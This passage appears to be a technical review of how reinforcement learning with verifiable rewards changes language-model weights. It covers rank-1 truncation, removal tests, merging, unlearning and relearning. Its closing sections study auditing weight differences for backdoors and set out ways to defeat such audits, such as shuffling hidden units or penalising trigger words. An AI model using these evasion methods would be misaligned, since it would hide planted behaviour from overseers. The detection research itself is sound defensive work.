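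Ordinary GRPO earned much higher rewards during training than the version with substitution, but its test accuracy was only slightly higher. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting. On their account, the remaining components help the model score higher on the training questions but do little for new ones.

Overfitting usually shows up as test accuracy that falls or stalls while training scores rise, but here ordinary GRPO still did at least as well on the test. Training reward is also an odd measure of overfitting. The model answers each batch of questions before it learns from them, so every training question is new to it during the first pass through the data. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so that pass takes about 234 updates, and a high reward during it can't come from memorising the questions.

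Training reward and test accuracy could also differ for other reasons. The reward may include credit for format that an accuracy test ignores. Rewards come from randomly sampled answers, so if the test used each model's most likely answer, components that made sampling more reliable would raise the reward without changing the test score. Timing may also matter, because the training curve includes the steps just after each substitution, when the model has lost most of its recent changes. A test just before the next substitution would measure the model after ten steps of unrestricted training, when its ΔW no longer has rank 1.

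Substitution could also simply slow learning down. After the first one, ΔW consists of a single component, and if that component is rescaled to the full norm, it has a head start in the next SVD. Suppose the old component is a single entry of 10, and the next ten steps add entries of 1, 1 and 3:

```
accumulated change  =  10  1        leading component  =  9.9  1.4
                        1  3                              1.4  0.2
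```

The largest new entry, 3, shrinks to 0.2 because it shares neither a row nor a column with the old entry. In a large matrix, most of what the model learned in ten steps would be lost in the same way, unless it shared the output or input direction already in place.

One could distinguish slow learning from overfitting by continuing the run with substitution until its reward matched that of ordinary GRPO, then comparing the two models on the test under identical sampling. The model trained with substitution should do better if the remaining components had caused overfitting, and about equally well if substitution had only slowed learning.

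### Instruction following, knowledge and safety

The models trained with substitution also did markedly worse on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. Ye and colleagues suspected that the repeated replacement of weights might be to blame, so they also took finished models and truncated each one once. Besides SafetyBench, they used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and the knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Each cell gives the score of the fully trained model, then that of the model rebuilt from its rescaled leading components:

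| Model | IFEval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

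In the four Qwen-based models, 15 of the 16 scores fell, while Qwen3-8B's IFEval score rose by three points. The stated uncertainties are mostly one to two points, so a single three-point drop would be weak evidence of a real loss, but so many drops are hard to attribute to chance. On the knowledge and safety tests, every drop was between 2.6 and 4.5 points. Because these losses are similar in size, they look more like mild general damage than the loss of particular abilities.

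The Llama model instead improved on three of the four tests, including a 21-point gain on SafetyBench. Ye and colleagues attribute this to its SFT stages, since the other four models were trained with RLVR alone. They suggest that SFT changes the weights so much that the leading component captures other knowledge besides reasoning, and that truncation may then undo some forgetting. A simpler possibility is that SFT damaged these abilities through many components, and truncation removed most of them. Scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it started from, would help to decide between these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include them.

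### Do the remaining components protect other abilities?

Ye and colleagues conclude that the remaining components "play a crucial role in preserving the model's non-reasoning abilities". For one model they also give the scores from before RLVR, and these make that reading hard to accept as it stands:

| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 78.7 | 74.6 | 45.0 | 78.3 |
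| After RLVR | 78.2 | 74.3 | 52.9 | 77.4 |
| Rescaled leading components only | 74.6 | 71.2 | 49.6 | 73.2 |

The base model scored 78.3 on SafetyBench without any ΔW, so it didn't need the remaining components to reach that score. The rebuilt model's drop to 73.2 must therefore come from what the researchers added. The same is true of IFEval and MMLU. On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, RLVR raised the score by eight points and the rebuilt model recovers 58% of that gain, so its lower score than the full RLVR model's is not a sign of forgetting.

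Full RLVR lowered this model's scores on the other three tests by less than a point, which seems typical. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO on mathematics had little effect on two other Qwen2.5 models' scores on IFEval, MMLU-Pro and a set of general reasoning tasks.

That leaves two explanations for the drop. Training may have given the leading component a harmful side effect that the remaining components offset. Or the leading component may be harmless at its original scale, and the rescaling causes the drop.

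The amplification in this model was probably far larger than the factor of five in Cai and colleagues' DAPO run. Ye and colleagues list only 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-R1's 196 matrices as having a second singular value that is at most 70% of the first. If a matrix has 3,584 singular values, and all but the first decline in a straight line from 60% of the first to zero, the combined norm of those smaller values is 0.6 × √(3584/3), or about 21 times the leading singular value. The rescaling would therefore multiply the leading component by about 21.

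Adding the leading components to the base model without rescaling them, then rerunning SafetyBench, would distinguish between the two explanations. A score near 78 would mean that the rescaling causes the harm, while a score well below 78 would mean that the leading components are themselves harmful and the rest of ΔW compensates for them. The test should also cover mathematics, since preserving the SafetyBench score is of little use if the gain in mathematics is lost.

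A milder truncation did almost no harm. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, kept the strongest 1% of the components of each ΔW and projected them onto the base model's singular directions, without rescaling. For OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, the IFEval score fell from 92.42 to 92.05, and the score on a set of programming problems rose from 67.6 to 69.1. This fits the idea that rescaling causes the harm, though 1% of the components still includes dozens of directions per matrix. That model's reinforcement learning also covered instruction following, so the strongest components may include what it learned there.

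### A case where the rest does offset harm

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, split a weight change differently and tested both parts. Before any reinforcement learning, they used a matrix called the Fisher information to estimate the directions in which a small change to the weights most alters the model's output probabilities. The estimate used the model's own answers, without rewards. They kept six directions for the whole model, each involving all 596 million weights, rather than a leading component for every matrix.

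They then trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO on MATH for 40 steps and divided the change into the part along those six directions and everything else. The scores are averages over three runs on 512 held-out problems:

| Change added to the base model | Accuracy | Recovered gain | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0% | about 580 |
| Six sensitive directions | 59.7% | 59% | 2,347–3,626 |
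| Everything else | 51.5% | 28% | 699–970 |
| Both parts, recombined | 69.7% | 97% | 2,397–3,032 |
| Full training | 70.4% | 100% | 2,395–2,964 |

The six directions mostly make the model write longer answers before it gives a final result. On GSM8K, which the model had not trained on, adding only these directions cut accuracy nearly in half when the scoring required a set answer format. Adding only the rest of the change from training raised that score by 6.9 points, and adding both matched full training. Lin and colleagues added each part at the size it had in training, so amplification can't explain the harm. In this case, the rest of the change offsets damage done by the six directions.

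However, the damage was to the format of the answers. With lenient scoring, the six directions improved GSM8K accuracy and raised MMLU by roughly four to five points. Some of the losses that Ye and colleagues measured could be of the same kind, since a model loses points on questions it can answer when its response rambles without finishing or is in the wrong format. Counting such responses would show how many of the losses have this cause.

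A component can account for much of the gain in a finished model without being needed to learn it. Removing the six directions from the finished model left 28% of the gain. When Lin and colleagues instead blocked movement along them throughout training, the model reached 59.6%, or 59% of the gain. Training evidently produced some of the same improvement in other ways, including through longer answers.

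How much of the gain comes from the concentrated part also depends on the setting. The prompt in these runs discouraged Qwen3 from reasoning at length, which made it easy for the six directions to improve its score. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with an ordinary prompt, they added only 1.3 to 2.4 points, while the rest of the update added 3.3 to 4.4.

### How rounding can fake a removal

Lin and colleagues also found an error that can make a removed component look more necessary than it is. When they subtracted the six directions from the high-precision copy of the weights and then rounded to bfloat16, accuracy on a development set dropped to 45.7%, almost the same as the base model's 45.5%. When they adjusted the rounded weights until nothing was left along the six directions, the same kind of model scored 53.8%.

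This happens because rounding removes more of the weight change than of the subtraction. The weight change is spread thinly over many weights, so rounding wipes out many of its small entries. In the main example, this removes about 36% of the change's movement along a sensitive direction. The subtraction is concentrated in very few weights (about one in 100,000 hold half of the leading direction's energy), where it is large enough to survive rounding. Subtracting 100 units when only 64 remain leaves −36, so the edited model moves backwards along that direction.

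Adding that backward push to the correctly edited model reproduced the whole drop. Rounding the same high-precision weights to other number formats restored accuracy to between 52.5% and 54.4%. Any removal test that edits high-precision weights and then rounds them could go wrong in this way, especially if the removed direction is concentrated in a few weights.

### Removal in robot policies

The removal test closest to the rank-1 claim is the one with the top four singular directions in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*. It covers only the robot-control models' timestep modules. These models start from random noise and turn it into a movement over a few denoising steps, and the timestep modules tell the rest of the network which step it is on. For π0.5, the success rates were:

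| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Full change to timestep modules | Top four directions only | Without the top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.0% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 79.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 95.4% | 99.0% | 96.6% | 51.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 82.8% | 91.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% |
| ManiSkill | 42.2% | 87.5% | 88.4% | 53.8% |
| MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.6% | 66.6% | 22.6% |
| CALVIN | 61.8% | 87.0% | 86.7% | 48.7% |

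The top four directions recovered 89% to 102% of the gain on the three benchmarks where training helped most, but only 33% to 77% on the three LIBERO sets, where the starting policy was already good.

Removing the top four components left the policy worse than before training on every benchmark except ManiSkill. The drop was by far the largest on LIBERO-Object, where success fell from 95.4% to 51.8%. The remaining components are therefore harmful by themselves in this model, and the top four normally offset that harm, which is the reverse of what Ye and colleagues propose. The test itself could have caused part of the harm, because the researchers left the modules' bias terms (constants added to each output) unchanged. If these terms kept their trained values, they no longer matched the edited weights.

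The low rank here comes from the small set of inputs, a cause that doesn't apply to language models. A timestep module's only input is the denoising step. If the robot uses five steps, each of the module's matrices receives only five different input vectors at a time, so each gradient has a rank of at most five. Ordinary imitation training draws steps from a continuous range, and its updates needed 250 to 650 directions to hold 95% of their energy, compared with 6 to 30 for reinforcement learning. When the researchers restricted imitation training to the same few steps, its updates became low-rank too, which suggests that rewards have little to do with it. In the attention and feed-forward matrices, which receive varied inputs, reinforcement learning produced high-rank changes.

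The same paper reports that timestep modules in image and video models trained with reinforcement learning needed 29% to 80% of the available rank, again measured as the number of directions that hold 95% of the energy. Nobody tested truncated versions of these models, so this is not evidence of how many directions their gains require. The detailed results also include much lower ranks for some of the image models.

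### The missing test in language models

None of these studies removes only the leading component of ΔW from a language model trained with RLVR. The robot results are a poor guide to what would happen, because a few directions hold most of the energy of the change in those policies, and removing them undoes most of the training. In Cai and colleagues' DAPO run, removing the leading component would leave over 96% of the energy. Several of the next components also improved reasoning when added alone, so much of the gain would probably remain.

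The chess model in *The Weight of Silence* would be a better candidate for a clear result. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61% and stopped it from announcing false checkmates. In the matrix that changed most, a feed-forward matrix in layer 19, a single direction accounts for 89% of the energy of the change. The paper's removal experiments act on the model's internal "thought" vectors and don't alter the weights. As a next step, the paper proposes adding the dominant directions to the earlier model to see whether it plays more legal moves, or removing them from the trained one to see whether the share falls back towards 48%.

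## Can the gains be weakened, moved or removed through these components?

A developer might want to take part of an RLVR weight change out of a model, add it to another model, or keep it small during training:

```
remove    W₀ + ΔW − λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ      λ = 1 deletes the leading component, a smaller λ weakens it
move      W′ + λΔW                 W′ is the same matrix in another model
limit     W₀ + ΔW                  with a cap on the rank of ΔW or on the number of trained values
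```

Researchers have moved and limited weight changes many times, but the test of deleting only the leading component is still missing for language models.

### What deleting a component would add

Computing ΔW requires the base model's weights, so anyone who can delete ΔW's leading component can also undo the whole change by going back to the base model, or weaken it by adding only a fraction of ΔW to the base weights. Editing single components is therefore useful only if it is selective, for example if it removes the gain in mathematics but keeps the gain in instruction following from the same run. This would require the two gains to lie in different components.

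Ye and colleagues describe the leading component as a switch that activates reasoning. If so, deleting the component should turn reasoning off, but the evidence comes only from adding it.

A deletion test would have to subtract the component at its natural strength. Subtracting the rescaled version from Cai and colleagues' DAPO run would leave the component at about −4.2 times its natural strength, so a fall in accuracy could come from reversing the component rather than removing it.

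One published subtraction experiment has a similar problem. In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) computed a vector by subtracting the weights of a model trained on GSM8K with SFT from those of a model trained on the same problems with GRPO. Subtracting this vector from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lowered its GSM8K score from 45.1% to 33.4%, which they take as evidence that the vector contributes to reasoning. But the vector had never been added to that model, so the subtraction could not have removed it. They also report no control that subtracts a random vector of the same norm, which would show how much of the drop comes from the size of the weight change alone.

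### Leaving out one task's whole update

The clearest selective removal works with whole weight changes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a distilled 1.5B model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code with GRPO, and added all four weight changes to the base model. They then left out one change at a time:

| Benchmark | Base model | All four changes | Without the change for this task |
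|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 82.0% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| MMLU (science) | 34.9% | 48.0% | 37.5% |
| Knights & Knaves (logic) | 31.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 15.0% | 18.4% | 13.1% |

Each score returned to roughly the base model's level, while the average on the other three tasks changed by less than a point. A developer who expects to remove a skill later could therefore train it separately and store its weight change. This doesn't help with a model that learned all its skills in one run, because someone would first have to find which part of ΔW belongs to which skill.

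### Training a model to forget

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, tried to remove some mathematical ability from RLVR models by training them further with gradient ascent, which makes the solutions to chosen problems less likely. They wanted the models to lose ability in counting and probability, geometry, and number theory, but keep it on other MATH topics and on GSM8K.

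Their method, MAST, updates only 96 of the model's 112 attention matrices. It picks them by a score with three factors: the share of the RLVR change that lies outside the base matrix's principal directions, the size of the change, and how closely the change lines up with the gradient for forgetting. The table gives the number of problems solved after 50 steps:

| Model | Topics to forget (of 150) | Other MATH topics (of 200) | GSM8K (of 256) |
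|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base | 34 | 58 | 124 |
| After SFT | 43 | 79 | 191 |
| After SFT and RLVR | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| MAST | 37 | 76 | 190 |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, after SFT and RLVR | 41 | 74 | 171 |
| MAST | 32 | 57 | 176 |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 13 | 19 | 40 |

After MAST, the first model solved eight fewer problems in the topics to be forgotten, and its performance elsewhere barely changed. On the second model, MAST lowered scores by 6 points on the topics to be forgotten and by 8.5 points on the other MATH topics, which it was meant to preserve.

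A bigger problem is that RLVR had produced almost no gain to remove. Compared with SFT alone, the first model solved two more problems in the topics to forget and did slightly worse on the other two tests. MAST therefore removed mathematical ability that came mostly from SFT or the base model. Zhou and colleagues deliberately matched the accuracy of the two stages to compare their weight changes, but this makes the experiment a poor test of whether an RLVR gain can be removed.

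The score may also contribute little. On average, 99.98% of the change's energy lay outside the principal directions, and the change's cosine with the forgetting gradient was about 0.005. If most matrices are close to these averages, the ranking depends almost entirely on the size of the change. Updating only the 32 top-ranked matrices resulted in 44 solved problems, as did updating the 64 lowest-ranked ones. However, updating random sets of 96 matrices worked somewhat worse than updating the chosen set, with 182 to 186 GSM8K problems solved at a similar level of forgetting.

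Zhou and colleagues also found that how much a model appears to forget can depend on the measure. After MAST, the model gave lower probability to the worked solutions but higher probability to the short final answers, so measuring only the final answers' probabilities would have missed the loss.

Reasoning appears easy to damage by accident. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that two standard methods for removing hazardous knowledge also substantially lowered reasoning models' scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA.

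### Adding a weight change to another model

Adding one model's weight change to another model, often called task arithmetic, requires that the two share an architecture and usually a common ancestor. Zbeeb and colleagues added their weight change to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. GSM8K accuracy rose from 45.1% to 47.7% for the 1.5B model and from 55.3% to 58.9% for the 7B model. Their headline gains of about five points come from a comparison in which they also told the edited model, but not the unedited one, to think step by step.

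The paper is inconsistent about what the vector contains. In one place, GRPO continues from the SFT model, so the vector is the RLVR weight change. In another, GRPO and SFT start from the same model, so the vector is the GRPO change minus the SFT change. Since SFT usually changes weights far more than GRPO does, the vector would then be mostly a reversed SFT update.

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, avoid this problem by always running reinforcement learning after SFT. They teach a model a set of documents with SFT, train it with reinforcement learning to use that knowledge, and keep only the weight change from the second stage. They then add that change to a model that has learned different documents. On SQuAD questions answered without the passage, the resulting model scored 56.9%, compared with 47.0% for SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own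 training data. On ToolBench, a test of using software tools, the transferred change raised success rates by 10.3 points on average, including in categories that reinforcement learning had not covered.

These experiments move the whole weight change. The main evidence on moving the leading component alone comes from Ji and colleagues, who found that the rescaled component improved a vision-language model more than the full change did.

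### Merging two RLVR models

Merging combines the weight changes from several models into one model. The simplest method averages the weights, which for two models with the same base W₀ gives W₀ + ½ΔW_A + ½ΔW_B. TIES, a common alternative, first drops the smallest changes. Where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, it keeps only the changes whose sign has the larger total magnitude.

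In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu and colleagues found that such methods do badly on RLVR models. These are the results for one pair with the same base:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 85.97% | 71.48% |
| First RLVR model | 87.33% | 72.54% |
| Second RLVR model | 90.82% | 80.06% |
| Average of the two | 82.41% | 63.02% |
| TIES | 74.90% | 55.04% |
| SAR-Merging | 86.59% | 70.78% |

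The paper proposes SAR-Merging as a remedy. Where the two changes to a weight have opposite signs, it keeps the change from the model whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight. It then randomly drops some of the smaller changes that only one model made, and scales up those it keeps. SAR-Merging beats the other methods by a wide margin, but the merged model scores slightly below the base model on MATH, so the merge has lost the whole gain on that benchmark.

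For contrast, Wu and colleagues averaged two SFT models and report a MATH score 13 points above the mean of the two. That mean is low because one of the models scored only 45.54%. The merged model's 71.92% is about the same as the other SFT model's 71.52% and the base model's 71.48%. The GSM8K result is more impressive, since the merged model scored 94.16% and neither SFT model reached 87%.

They attribute the RLVR failures to the weight changes being nearly orthogonal. They argue that each run finds its own shortcut, and that merging two runs produces a model with neither. They also compared the activations of parent and merged models, reduced to two dimensions, and found that the merged RLVR model lay in a less stable region than the merged SFT model. That comparison covers only one pair of each kind.

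### Others merged RLVR models successfully

Zhu and colleagues, in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, give near-orthogonality as the reason merging works. They also tried merging only the leading component of each task's change. They report the share of accuracy retained, but their scores allow a calculation of the recovered gain, here over six benchmarks and relative to models trained on one task each:

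| Merge | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the whole changes | 71% | 52% |
| Leading components only | 73% | 67% |
| TIES | 87% | 79% |
| Sum, then brief further training | 116% | 123% |

Merging only the leading components therefore works at least as well as merging the whole weight changes, which is good evidence that these components account for much of the gain. In the 1.5B model, however, the merged components recovered 96% of the gain on MATH-500 but only 14% of the gain in coding, where the scores are noisy.

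Their theorem doesn't establish that the changes are orthogonal. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group of answers, so whatever the answers' gradients have in common cancels out. From this they derive an upper bound on the inner product of two tasks' gradients. But that bound is just the product of the bounds on the two gradients' lengths, so two short gradients can satisfy it while pointing in the same direction.

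Near-orthogonal weight changes can also interfere with each other when combined. For example, the two rank-1 matrices from the LoRA discussion have a cosine of zero, but both add (6, 6, 3) to the output for the input (1, 2, 2). Their sum adds (12, 12, 6), twice the intended amount, while their average adds the right amount. If each change affected the output only for its own task's inputs, the sum would be right and the average would halve both effects. We can't tell these cases apart from a cosine of zero between the weight changes, because the cosine doesn't depend on which inputs occur.

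Orthogonality also doesn't explain why the average of two good models scores below their base model. If the only problem were that averaging halves each change, the score should fall between those of the base model and the two models being averaged.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in testing. For the distilled 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1 before any RLVR, Zhu and colleagues report 82.0% on MATH-500, while Wu and colleagues report 33.92% on MATH, from which those 500 problems come. Wu and colleagues also list a coding model that solves 57% of MATH but under 5% of the much easier GSM8K. Their scoring probably rejects many correct solutions, perhaps because long answers get cut off or finish in an unexpected format. If so, a merge that changed only the length or format of answers would look like a loss of ability.

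The models also differ. Zhu and colleagues trained their models with the same recipe on different tasks, whereas Wu and colleagues mostly merged separately released models that had all been trained on mathematics.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compared merging separately trained models with training one model on all the tasks. McClendon trained one LoRA version of Qwen3-8B on easier tasks and another on harder tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated apps. The base model completed 6.6% of 168 test tasks. The separate, merged and jointly trained models each completed 12% to 16%, with no significant differences among them. Each of these scores has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so the test could have missed a substantial difference.

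Developers may merge anyway if training on several domains at once makes a model worse. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company model whose instruction following declined whenever its developers used GRPO on several domains together, so they trained separate experts and merged them. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) proposes a new merging method for such models that treats weights changed by only one model differently from weights changed by several. In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues merge only the changes in singular directions and keep the base model's singular values. They report that their method had the highest overall scores among those they tested that need no further data.

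### Capping the rank or the number of trained values

A cap on rank would do little to limit RLVR, since rank-1 training often matches full training in mathematics. A cap on the number of trained values would have to be extremely low, since the 7B instruction model in the TinyLoRA experiments got 66% of the gain with only 13. Morris and colleagues report that training a single value raised GSM8K accuracy by about four points, and that larger models need fewer values to reach 95% of their best performance. A fixed cap would therefore restrict larger models less.

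The cap would also limit supervised fine-tuning (SFT) more than RLVR. At 13 values, SFT learned much less than reinforcement learning did, so a developer would lose most of the benefit of SFT before the cap made much difference to RLVR.

*Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) found that restricting an edit's rank sometimes made the edit work better. The experiments edited facts in a model with only 31 million weights, trained on artificial data, so the result may not apply to reasoning in a large model. Still, it is another reason not to treat low rank as a safety limit.

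When Lin and colleagues blocked the six sensitive directions throughout training, the model still reached 59% of the full gain. A developer who wants a smaller gain can more simply stop training early or add back only part of the weight change ΔW.

### How quickly a removed gain could return

No study discussed here removes an RLVR gain and then measures how fast it returns. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurements, using small models trained from scratch. The researchers taught one model all four arithmetic operations, then tried to remove multiplication and division.

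Researchers started with a model that could multiply and divide, and trained it until its outputs were almost identical to those of an ideal model that had never seen either operation. When they then trained both models on multiplication and division for up to 500 steps, the first model regained the ability much faster than the ideal model learned it. Matching the ideal model's outputs had hidden the ability but left most of it in the weights.

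Training a new model with random starting weights to copy the outputs worked much better, and that model relearned about as slowly as the ideal one. A variant called UNDO uses less compute by starting from a partly randomised copy of the old weights. At its strongest setting, it produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute.

For RLVR, this remedy can achieve little. The ideal model here is one that never went through RLVR, which is the base model. Even perfect removal would therefore only return the model to where the original run started, and RLVR is known to work from there. In TinyLoRA's main runs, getting most of the gain from that point took three passes over 8,523 problems with eight answers each, or about 205,000 sampled answers. Making the gain harder to relearn than that would mean damaging the base model's mathematical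 ability.

If a developer releases the weights, one person can do this retraining and share the result with everyone else. The 196 trained values that recovered 87% of the 7B instruction model's gain take 392 bytes at 16 bits each, and the 13-value version takes 26 bytes. Anyone with the same base weights, code and random seed could rebuild the full update from such a file. Nobody has tested whether a file made for the base model also works on a model edited to remove the gain, but it must work if the edit restores the base weights exactly.

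Much of the ability may be available without changing the weights. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes adding learned vectors to a base model's activations at chosen points in its answers. For two models trained with reinforcement learning, with 1.5 and 32 billion weights, this recovered about 77% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the trained one on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Random vectors of the same size made the base model worse. This method could still be used even if ΔW were completely reversed.

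## Can an auditor learn from these components what training did?

If a few directions in each matrix account for most of what RLVR changed, an auditor could study those directions instead of billions of weights. With the weights from before and after training, the auditor could check which inputs align with a component's input direction, and compare its output direction with the model's vocabulary to see which tokens it makes more likely. To test an interpretation, the auditor can remove the direction from the model's activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

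Researchers have tried several versions of this audit, but almost always on models with behaviours planted by other kinds of training.

### Monitoring the top directions

To build a monitor, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the two matrices in every layer whose output goes directly into the activations passed between layers, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each ΔW. They run ordinary prompts through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each direction. The monitor flags any prompt that produces a value outside the range for that direction.

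If new prompts resemble the old ones, the n-th prompt has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls below 1% only after 256,000 prompts, although the actual rate can be much lower.

| Models tested | Triggered or off-limits requests flagged | False alarms on ordinary prompts |
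|---|---|---|
| Backdoors from LoRA fine-tuning | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors from full fine-tuning | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from PPO with poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Models trained to forget a topic | 36–95% | 0.7–1.8% |

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The 67% result comes from a model whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI". These also occurred in the ordinary prompts, so the monitor had already counted the backdoor's activity as normal. The monitor did much better with rarer triggers.

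Removing directions gave some causal evidence. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology, removing them restored 77% of the original score on a test of that knowledge.

Zhong and Raghunathan do not describe any of their models as trained with RLVR. The PPO models come closest, but their rewards came from human preferences rather than a checker. In one of these models, the direction used to illustrate a clean separation between prompts with and without the trigger is only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who looked only at the leading components could miss it.

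They also audited three released chat models by having GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emojis, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen used emojis most often, in 50% of test answers, but OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in only 6%, even though Llama had more emoji directions than OLMo. The number of directions is therefore at best a rough guide to how often a model does something. An audit can also miss a topic entirely. None of the directions concerned political content, which made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the OLMo training data they sampled.

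### Traces in activations and outputs

An auditor can instead compare the two models' activations on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They averaged each model's activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then subtracted one average from the other. They translated the difference into tokens and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what it had learned in training.

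A GPT-5 agent given information from the activation differences and allowed five questions to the models identified the broad training objective of 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. Without the activation differences, an agent with 50 questions identified 39%. Every model in the test had an objective to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one that wasn't there.

None of the 33 models had gone through RLVR. Their training was narrow, for example on documents that all promoted the same false facts. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left almost no readable trace. An RLVR run on thousands of varied problems may also leave only a weak trace, unless the answers share a feature such as a stock opening.

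*Diff Mining* (2026) uses only output probabilities to list the tokens that fine-tuning makes more likely on ordinary text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared all three approaches on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, measuring how high a word that names the backdoor ranked among 72,558 candidates.

For the weight-based method, they took the four strongest output directions of each relevant ΔW. The best version translated these directions into tokens with an estimate of how later layers transform them, called the J++-lens. It put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The table gives the ranks for a backdoor that makes the model mention whales, along with three attempts to hide it:

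| Auditor compares | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words penalised on normal prompts | Hidden units shuffled | Only input-reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

A developer can defeat the weight comparison without changing what the model computes by reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the matrices before and after them to match. Subtracting the base weights then pairs unrelated units, so ΔW becomes mostly noise. An auditor might undo the reordering by matching similar units, which should be easier when the update is as small as RLVR's.

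Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts but normal answers throughout. Refusal words ranked high in one LoRA model that complied with harmful requests when triggered, but they ranked just as high in its control. The ranking therefore showed that training involved refusals but did not reveal the backdoor, because a strong direction can come from the training material alone.

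Input directions have the same limitation. In four of six models, the trigger ranked first or second on the strongest input directions of the matrices that read the activations, but it also ranked high in the controls for those models. A matrix's gradients depend on its inputs, so its input directions reflect the training text, which in most RLVR runs would be mathematics.

### Asking a language model to read the weights

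*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) automated the last step of the audit. A script turns the weight change into a one-page list of affected tokens, and a language model compares the list with a description of what the update should do. The main test used Gemma 3 270M models that generate code. When triggered, the backdoored ones sent web requests to a different host.

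The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones. If one update in a hundred had a backdoor, these rates would produce about 85 correct alarms and 217 false ones per 10,000 updates. An alarm would therefore be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the update had a backdoor. In 12 attempts, the reviewer never detected a one-character change to a host name.

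The strongest directions alone were not enough. In three updates, the top 16 output directions held only 15% to 19% of the energy of the change to the final feed-forward matrix in a typical layer. These directions showed both the old and the new ending of the host name in only ten of 17 backdoored models used to develop the method. Bulut therefore added a second table based on the whole change to the last layer's feed-forward part.

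Low rank did not make updates easier to read either. The reviewer flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from their weights. When it instead saw which tokens became more likely on six example tasks, it flagged 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes. In this setting, a small test of the models' outputs worked better than reading their weights.

Two other studies ask language models to interpret weights more directly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that frontier models, given only the weights and no way to run code, could often tell which small model was suspicious but not what it did. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behaviour. Adapters trained on rank-1 changes also worked on full weight changes, but the behaviours were again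 planted rather than gains from RLVR.

### A rank-1 reasoning adapter

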